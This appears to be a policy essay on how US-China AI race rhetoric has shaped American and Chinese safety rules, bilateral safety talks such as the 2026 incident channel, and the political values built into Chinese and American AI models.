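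This is the best American evidence that talk of a race can weaken safety rules. The president gave competition as his reason at the time, and he was talking about a specific testing measure. But he used the dominance frame, since his "everybody" includes America's democratic allies.

People close to the decision gave several other explanations. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was something "doomers" wanted. Others questioned giving the Treasury a leading role in cybersecurity, or blamed personal feuds. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that some chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also reportedly lobbied against the order, though Musk and Meta said the conversations with Trump happened only after he had decided.

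Anthropic and OpenAI favored the voluntary system, according to Fortune (2026). They were among the companies that had written most about the need for democratic AI to prevail. If the values frame made companies hostile to testing, these two should have opposed the order.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, twelve days after cancelling the first. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the new order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and gave the commerce secretary a role in consultations. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions "global AI dominance" and foreign threats but doesn't name China.

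The harm to safety was therefore a short delay and a much shorter testing period. China wasn't the only reason for these changes, because companies had already been pushing for a 14-day limit. The United States also ended up with more federal oversight than it had before Mythos. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the June order as a fundamental change from a hands-off approach.

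### From "hoax" to auditors

The administration's position kept changing after June. In August officials circulated a draft order for a body through which AI companies would regulate themselves, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order made no progress. On September 14, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". By then, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wanted a coordinated slowdown. Garekar (2026) says in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump refused because he saw AI leadership as central to competition with China.

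Two weeks later, the White House announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement with the industry. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. Reuters reported in December that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

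Trump's remarks remained inconsistent after that. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The race narrative was much the same throughout these months, so it can't explain why policy moved in both directions. Mythos and public opinion are better explanations for the move towards oversight. Axios describes growing hostility to AI, including among Republicans. Days before the cancelled signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies asked for mandatory testing. The race narrative may explain why the measures stayed voluntary. It's too early to know whether the accord will improve safety, since none of its deadlines has passed and a company can hire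 an auditor without letting it examine much.

Chip exports are another sign that the government isn't only trying to beat China to AGI. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China in return for the US government receiving 25% of the revenue. A government determined to stop China from building AGI first would have blocked those sales. The decision fits better with Sacks's idea of winning. He had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips.

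### The case for sacrificing regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri examines the argument behind many of these decisions, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It has three steps:

1. A country that gets ahead in AI can stay ahead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down, so removing them helps a country get ahead.
3. The extra speed protects the country more than the rules would have.

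Abiri thinks all three are wrong. AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, good rules can speed up innovation, and deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely. If every country follows the argument, each gives up its protections and none gains a lasting advantage.

His evidence against the first step is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a strong objection to the claim that a few months of deregulation would secure a permanent lead. But a gap in scores doesn't convert directly into months, and the United States has stayed some months ahead since then. A short lead could also matter a lot if AI starts improving itself, although Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could erase any advantage.

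Fast copying is also a problem for Abiri's side. If Chinese developers can reproduce a dangerous American capability within months, an American testing rule may only postpone the danger. The delay would still be useful if defenders used it to fix their systems, which was the purpose of giving the government early access to models like Mythos.

On the second step, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, and one review found that such regulation generally had little effect on competitiveness. AI companies may be more sensitive to delay because they release models so often. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, accept that a laboratory taking part would release its model later than one that didn't.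 They note that developers recently released six models in three months.

How much a safety rule slows a developer depends on what the rule delays. A developer can keep training its next model while the government tests the current one, so a 90-day wait before release needn't put its research 90 days behind. Disclosure rules should slow developers even less. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Californian companies have kept releasing some of the world's best models, though one year under a light law is weak evidence of what a strict one would do.

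The third step is the hardest to test because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. The government's response to Mythos gives Abiri's argument some support. After attacking regulation for more than a year, the administration decided that the model's hacking abilities justified giving the government access before release. Officials evidently thought some safety measures were worth a delay, even in a race.

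Abiri is also right that companies and politicians use the argument constantly. There is less evidence for the spiral his title suggests, in which each country's deregulation drives the other's. The main federal attempt to ban state rules failed in the Senate, California passed a new law, and Washington added a testing framework.

### Which frame did they use?

Abiri groups most of these arguments under national security, but some of his examples appeal more directly to political values. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". At another Senate hearing that year, a technology trade group warned that too much regulation would give "authoritarian nations" an advantage. The deployment claim is about these appeals to values, but they don't seem to have prevented new rules at the time,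 since Biden issued his order three months after Amodei testified.

Vice President Vance's Paris speech is harder to classify because it combined a warning about authoritarian regimes with the ordinary business argument that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Putting both in one speech may have made deregulation sound more principled, but it doesn't show that concern about authoritarianism produced the policy.

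Security arguments have been used both for and against AI safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz used one to oppose SB 1047, while the June 2026 order used one to justify giving the National Security Agency a part in testing. The dominance frame was used more consistently against rules, although the White House was also using it while it negotiated the accord.

### Competition between American companies

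The best-documented cases of rushed testing involve rivalry between American companies.

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI's safety team had to fit its tests into one week to meet the launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

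The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Companies have also written competition into their safety policies. That same month, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The condition applies equally to a Chinese developer and a Californian one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to keep such a commitment alone while competitors rushed ahead.

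Chinese competition can speed up deployment without any talk of values. After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added that "we will pull up some releases". He used neither the values frame nor the security frame, and treated DeepSeek as he might have treated Google. His statement is some of the clearest evidence that a Chinese company changed an American release schedule.

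Some of these accounts come from anonymous employees, and executives may have had worries about China that went unreported. But the rivals named in the accounts are mostly American, and commercial pressure is enough to explain what happened, since OpenAI would want to launch before Google even if American officials stopped talking about democracy.

Anthropic's decision on Mythos shows that a company can hold back a model despite this pressure. Anthropic used the values frame as much as any developer, but it still kept Mythos from the public because it judged the danger too great. This may have been easier because nobody else had released a comparable model. In models of AI races, too, a developer with a comfortable lead can take more safety precautions.

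### China's rules before release

China has loosened some of its rules on releasing AI and tightened others. In April 2023 regulators published draft rules for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The final version, published that July, dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that everything a system produced be accurate. Abiri cites Reuters, which called the final rules "far less onerous" than the draft. Providers still had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values".

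Scholars whom Abiri cites suggest that competition with the United States influenced the change. One of them, Angela Huyue Zhang, argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But Chinese officials make these decisions in private, so Abiri has to infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts. Even without a race, regulators would have had good reasons to relax the draft, because the government wanted economic growth in 2023 and no chatbot could have met the accuracy requirement.

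Later rules added requirements. A 2024 technical standard set a minimum of 2,000 questions for developers to use in testing their systems, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. American export controls and talk of an AI race were at their height in those years, so the rivalry didn't cause the rules to loosen steadily.

Much of this testing checks for political and social content that the government doesn't want people to see, and the 2024 standard has far less on whether a system could escape human control. China would probably censor its chatbots even without a foreign rival, so these rules are poor evidence of whether competition would weaken Chinese rules against accidents.

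## Has the message crowded out US–China cooperation on AI safety?

Six meetings between 2023 and 2026 make up most of the official record of US–China cooperation on AI safety, and none produced a binding treaty.

| Meeting | What the two governments committed to | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Studying the risks of frontier AI together, along with 26 other countries and the European Union | Any rules or deadlines |
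| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing; officials exchanged views | Whether they would meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | How either side could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing binding; contact on AI resumed | What form the talks would take |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Who would run the channel, and what counts as an incident |
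| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in major military decisions | The exact wording |

If talk of democracy and autocracy crowds out cooperation, we would expect fewer or weaker agreements when American leaders talk that way.

### From Bletchley Park to Lima

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak rejected this values argument against safety cooperation. China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

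On the second day, a smaller group of countries that Britain considered like-minded agreed with AI companies on a role for governments in testing new models. China wasn't part of that group, and it wasn't a member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched with its partners a year later. These are two of the clearest cases of governments choosing partners for safety work partly by their politics. But testing whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons also reveals what the model can do, so governments also had a military reason to leave China out.

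President Biden often described world politics as a contest between democracies and autocracies. On November 15, 2023, he and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. At a press conference a few hours later, a reporter asked Biden whether he still considered Xi a dictator, and he said yes. China's foreign ministry called the remark extremely wrong, but the talks went ahead in Geneva the following May.

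The Geneva meeting was a disappointment for other reasons. Before it, American officials had said they would not negotiate over their technology controls. Afterward, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. On the same day, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and computer chips. The two sides never held a second round.

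The United States and China still cooperated in some easier ways in 2024. Each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI. In Lima in November, Biden and Xi said humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader gave up much, since neither country was known to be planning to give that decision to AI.

### Two years without talks

After Geneva, the two governments held no official talks on AI for about two years. Biden was president for the first eight months and Trump for the rest. Trump's administration talked less about democracy than Biden's had, so if Biden's rhetoric had been the main obstacle, talks should have become easier in January 2025. Instead, Washington grew less interested in joint statements. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed.

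Other disputes explain the silence better. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over US arms sales to Taiwan. In 2025, Trump escalated a trade war, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers depend on. AI returned to the leaders' agenda after the two countries agreed on a trade truce. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Beijing and Washington summits together produced agreements on tariffs, investment and better communication about AI risks.

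### What happened to the incident channel

The two governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and they evidently didn't need to use the same name for it to reach agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their nearly identical sentences about the channel side by side. The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes, but the Chinese text called them the "AI Dialogue".

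They have since said little about how it will work:

- On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, as the Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 reports in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*
- On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".
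- On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
- On November 19, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

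The dialogue was due to meet in November. By early December, there seem to have been no public reports that it had met as planned or that the alert channel was working.

Bessent described a further agreement when he returned from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would cover far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But China's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement, and nobody has published a text. The two governments could easily disagree later about what counts as a major action, or whether approving a computer's list of targets in a few seconds counts as human involvement.

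Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. A working line would still be useful. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers in China, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation.

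### Two presidents

Biden's administration used the values frame more often than Trump's, which has mostly used the dominance frame. Both administrations reached limited agreements with China but also went long periods without any. So agreements are possible despite strong values rhetoric, but they don't quickly follow when there is less of it.

The 2026 agreements are somewhat more ambitious, at least on paper. Biden got one meeting of officials and a sentence about nuclear weapons, while Trump got a continuing dialogue and a promise to report accidents. We would expect this if the values frame had done some harm and Trump had helped by using it less often. But more than the rhetoric changed between 2024 and 2026. AI models became much more capable, and by September 2026 the heads of the leading American laboratories were asking for a coordinated slowdown. Trump also wanted a trade deal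 and was unusually friendly with Xi. Ng reports that in Shenzhen he told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

The two administrations' rhetoric also overlapped. Because there are only two to compare, and they differed in many other ways, we can't tell whether Biden would have secured an incident channel with milder rhetoric.

The dominance frame has limited cooperation too. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He repeated the argument in Shenzhen in November, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

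### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On the weekend of September 12, 2026, less than two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI development to slow down for safety reasons. He argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips, but also cooperate with China on the pace of development, two aims that are in tension. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes him describing China as "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities" in the same sentence in which he says cooperation is necessary.

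Amodei's two demands are consistent if he thinks, as race models suggest, that a longer American lead would make a slowdown safer. A longer lead might also give China a reason to accept a deal, because it would have less hope of winning. But the offer looks much less attractive to Beijing, which would have to accept a slower pace while the United States used export controls to keep it in second place.

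China's foreign ministry responded on the Monday after the essay appeared, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook".

It is unclear whether they were objecting to the language or to the restrictions. "Fearmongering" is a complaint about language, but "containment provisions" is about policy and fits the chip controls much better than it fits the word "autocratic". "Cold War" could refer to either, since the original involved both an ideological contest and an effort to limit what the rival could buy.

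The chip restrictions were probably a larger grievance for China than the word "autocratic". If Amodei had deleted the word but still supported the chip restrictions, Global Times could have printed almost the same article. If he had kept the word and asked Washington to lift the restrictions, the newspaper might still have objected, but it would have lost its main accusation. China had also been complaining about American controls for years, including in Geneva. However, two short public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought.

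Chinese officials do sometimes object to the values frame itself. On November 16, a reporter asked Mao about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Even here, she was responding to a US action. Ideological language matters more to Beijing when it determines who can join a supply chain.

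The values frame can be an argument for the restrictions. Someone who fears what an autocracy would do with powerful AI has a reason to deny it chips, and the denial makes cooperation harder. This may be the most important way the frame can do harm, but the restrictions don't depend on the frame. When the Biden administration introduced them in 2022, its main reason was China's military, although it also mentioned human rights abuses. Bessent defends the American lead on security grounds, as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

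The quarrel over the essay had no visible effect on diplomacy. Xi flew to Washington as planned and agreed to the incident channel within two weeks of his foreign ministry's reply. Amodei doesn't speak for the American government, so Beijing could criticize him with little risk to its dealings with Trump.

### Evidence of crowding out

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, has described Chinese advocates of AI safety losing ground after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Her account matters because it concerns people inside China, who don't appear in summit statements. An adviser in Beijing who argues for caution needs to show that China won't be the only country being careful, which is harder when the US government opens its plan by announcing a race for dominance.

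This is evidence that American rhetoric can weaken the people most likely to support cooperation. But a race for dominance isn't a contest of values, so the account supports the broader complaint about the race narrative more than the narrower one about values. Chinese officials could also have reacted to the plan's policies rather than its language. And the setback didn't keep Xi from agreeing to the channel fourteen months later.

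In September 2026, Sacks suggested that what leaders say could also help cooperation. She told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging risks to both countries. By her standard, Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about safety and human control had some value even without a treaty.

In a more direct example from the American side, critics attacked Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to slow down AI development, for appearing with Chinese scientists to discuss its risks. A public discussion is among the easiest forms of safety cooperation, since it needs no inspectors and doesn't involve giving away chips. If politicians are attacked even for that, others may decide that meeting Chinese experts isn't worth the trouble.

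It's hard to know how many have decided that, because nobody records the meetings politicians avoid. Sanders's opponents also had reasons unrelated to China for criticizing him, including his views on regulation. The same politics didn't stop Trump from meeting Xi three times in 2026 and hugging him at the airport in Shenzhen. Like Reagan, Trump may have more freedom to deal with a rival than a senator on the left does.

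### Chips, copying and trade

Other obstacles to cooperation would remain if both governments stopped talking about their political systems.

Chip controls are the most obvious obstacle to cooperation. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took further steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies can rent. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations. Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety, so the controls don't prevent talks. But they probably limit what talks can achieve, because China has little reason to accept restraints on its AI from a country that already restricts its access to chips.

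Relaxing the controls might not help as much as Beijing's complaints suggest. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy with a license, because the country was trying to build its own. China might therefore keep treating American chips as a danger to its independence even if Washington allowed more sales.

Accusations of copying are a separate obstacle to cooperation. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. A developer can do this by asking another company's model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. China replies that Washington wants to suppress its companies and build a monopoly. This distrust will make it awkward for the two governments to compare safety tests. A good test of whether a model can design a cyberattack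 contains useful information about designing cyberattacks, and sharing the results reveals how capable the developer's model is. An American official could refuse to share those tests with any commercial rival accused of copying, including a democratic one.

The AI talks are also tied to trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations just before the Washington summit. The treasury secretary, who speaks for the US government on tariffs, has also been the main American spokesman for the incident channel. The link to trade may have helped put AI safety on the agenda, because both leaders wanted a successful summit and an incident channel was easy to announce. George Chen, a consultant interviewed by Ng, expected the governments to build trust on easier subjects such as farm exports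 before tackling AI and chips.

The connection to trade also makes safety cooperation easier to lose. The trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. If the truce ends and China then stops attending the AI dialogue, trade will be a better explanation than American officials' statements about autocracy.

Military tension affects cooperation on AI safety too. At the Washington summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Progress on AI incidents was therefore part of a wider effort to stop disputes from escalating, and a crisis over Taiwan could end both.

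### Is cooperation with Beijing an illusion?

Skeptics say that rhetoric can't crowd out cooperation that was never really available. They expect China to sign agreements, break them in secret and use the talks to get American restrictions lifted. They argue that if the American government believed China's promises, it might slow American laboratories while Chinese ones caught up.

Some history supports this view. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw less Chinese hacking of American businesses for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Emergency channels have a poor record too. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.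 China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

AI is also harder to monitor than ships or missiles. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a data center looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or running an online shop. A closed political system makes cheating easier to hide, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons program, so China's political system is relevant to whether it would keep its word.

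The skeptics' argument is strong against an unverified agreement to slow down, because a country that complied while the other cheated could lose its lead. It's much weaker against an incident channel. If China never sends an alert, the United States is no worse off than without the channel, as long as American officials don't treat silence as proof that nothing is wrong. Even one accurate warning from China about a model spreading out of control would make the channel worth setting up.

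China also has its own reasons to worry about AI accidents. A government that monitors its citizens' chat messages does not want to lose control of a powerful computer system. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. After the Washington summit, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, but also wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Such statements commit China to little, and they help it look more responsible than a US president who opposes regulation. The best way to judge their sincerity is to ask for something specific, such as a monthly joint test of the incident channel.

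The 2015 hacking agreement supports both sides of this argument. It seems to have reduced one kind of hacking for a time, which a purely illusory agreement would not have done. But it had no inspectors and no agreed punishment, and it didn't last.

### The scientists kept meeting

While official talks were stalled, scientists from the two countries continued to meet. The best-known series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two Canadian pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

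At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed several "red lines" that no AI system should cross. They said an AI system shouldn't copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its developers about what it can do. The group met in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025, the same week the White House published its Action Plan. In Shanghai, the scientists asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, and developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

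Chinese and American researchers also contributed to shared research priorities drawn up in Singapore in 2025, and experts from both countries have taken part in the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Bengio chairs. So neither the values frame nor the dominance frame has stopped specialists from agreeing about what is dangerous.

These meetings are a limited test because the participants had already decided that cooperation was worthwhile and can't commit their governments to anything. Beijing's reported travel warnings and the attacks on Sanders have also made this kind of contact harder. None of the first four International Dialogues took place in the United States.

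## Does the message lead states to build their values into exported models?

States exported technology to win allies long before they exported AI. The closest precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American program that offered other countries nuclear technology during the Cold War.

### Atoms for Peace

On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that nuclear technology should be used for medicine, farming and electricity. He proposed an international agency to which the nuclear powers would contribute uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. The United States also started signing agreements to help other countries build research reactors.

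A National Security Council policy from March 1955 called for American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology, partly to stop the Soviet Union from using it to "attract the allegiance of the uncommitted peoples of the world". The Soviet Union also offered reactors, first to its communist allies and later to countries such as Egypt.

Exporters attached conditions to their sales, since neither side could build political values into a reactor. American agreements generally required buyers to use the equipment peacefully and allow inspections. An early exception came in 1956, when Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully, but neither supplier got the right to inspect. On May 18, 1974, India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the test a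 peaceful explosion.

India was a democracy like the exporters, but that hadn't made it a safe customer. Competition with Moscow may have made the exporters less demanding, because a country that disliked their terms could go to the Soviets instead. But Canada also wanted to help a fellow member of the Commonwealth, and in 1956 there was no IAEA to carry out inspections. After the test, the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on stricter export rules.

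### China's content rules

An AI model can carry political positions, and Chinese law requires some of them. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or help people organize must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before its public launch.

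A technical document from 2024 set out what the assessment involves, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is the current national standard and took effect that November. In outline, a developer should:

1. Sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.
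2. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and compile at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.
3. Test the model. Under the 2024 document, at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions it was supposed to answer.
4. Give the results to the regulator, which can run its own tests.

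The questions that a model has to answer include some about China's political system and history, so the 5% limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything political. The model has to give answers that the regulator finds acceptable.

Tech Jack Solutions, a website on technology compliance, lists the national standard as recommended, not mandatory. But a company that needs the regulator's permission to launch has little reason to ignore it. Inspectors in the regulator's audits focused on how models answered politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment account quoted by Pan and Xu.

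As written, Article 2 of the 2023 rules applies them to services for the public in mainland China and exempts organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. An earlier House committee report, summarized in HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, accused DeepSeek of shaping its results to match Party propaganda "as required by Chinese law". That fairly describes DeepSeek's duties in China, but the 2023 rules don't place the same duty on a model that a company offers only abroad.

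In practice, few Chinese companies would want to sell foreigners a chatbot that attacked the Party, since their executives live in China and other laws apply to them. Training a separate model for export also costs money. Companies therefore often release the same model abroad that they prepared for the domestic test, with the same political slant.

### Two American orders

President Trump signed two orders about values and exports on July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan.

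The first, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order applies only to what the government buys, so companies can still sell the public models with any political slant.

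The order draws its examples from American disputes, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, and its argument doesn't involve China. A rule that calls one side's ideas dogma is also not obviously neutral. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, warn that governments can easily abuse neutrality rules because nobody can define neutrality objectively. They prefer rules that make developers disclose the choices behind a model's politics.

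The second order, on exporting "the American AI technology stack", created a program to help groups of companies sell complete packages abroad. Each package must include chips and data centers, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as education or farming. Sellers must obey export controls. The order is meant to spread American "standards, and governance models" and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology, but it doesn't require an exported model's outputs to favor any position on democracy, China or anything else.

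American companies may well sell the same model to federal agencies and foreign customers, so the procurement rule could affect exports as China's domestic rules do. But the pressure on American companies is much weaker, because they lose federal contracts if they ignore the rule, while a Chinese company that ignores China's rules can't launch at home.

The values frame is easier to find in American advertising. The AI Action Plan called for open models "founded on American values". The Australian Institute of International Affairs describes Trump's use of "American values" in relation to AI as more an ill-defined weapon against China than a coherent policy.

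OpenAI used similar language to promote OpenAI for Countries, a commercial program it launched in May 2025 to help governments build data centers, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and cultures, and fund local start-ups. The company said this would let countries build on "democratic AI rails" and avoid authoritarian versions of the technology. Its first partner, announced later that month, was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies with no political parties.

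Two months earlier, OpenAI had defined democratic AI partly by governments not using it to control their citizens. Its decision to start with the Emirates suggests that it didn't treat this definition as a condition of sale. OpenAI could still argue that Emiratis are better off with American AI than with Chinese AI. Adapting a chatbot to a country's culture could also mean leaving out what its rulers dislike, in which case the importer would be building its own values into the model.

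| Document | What it says about political values | What happens if a company ignores it | Does it cover models for foreigners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 rules | Uphold core socialist values | It can't legally launch in China | No |
| American procurement order | No deliberate partisan slant | It can lose federal contracts | No |
| American export order | Nothing about a model's answers | – | Yes |
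| AI Action Plan | Open models "founded on American values" | Nothing | Yes, as a goal |
| OpenAI for Countries | "Democratic" AI | Nothing | Yes, as advertising |

The two documents that demand something political from a model are both about domestic use, while the ones about foreigners demand nothing.

### What the models say

The American government's evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing center at the standards agency NIST. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of the DeepSeek models, V3.1, matched misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese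 ones, so most of its answers in both languages contained no such match.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. The Action Plan had ordered it to study Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, boasting that "American AI dominates". But independent researchers have found differences in the same direction.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each one 100 times in separate conversations. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They counted both refusals and answers that left out every key fact. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

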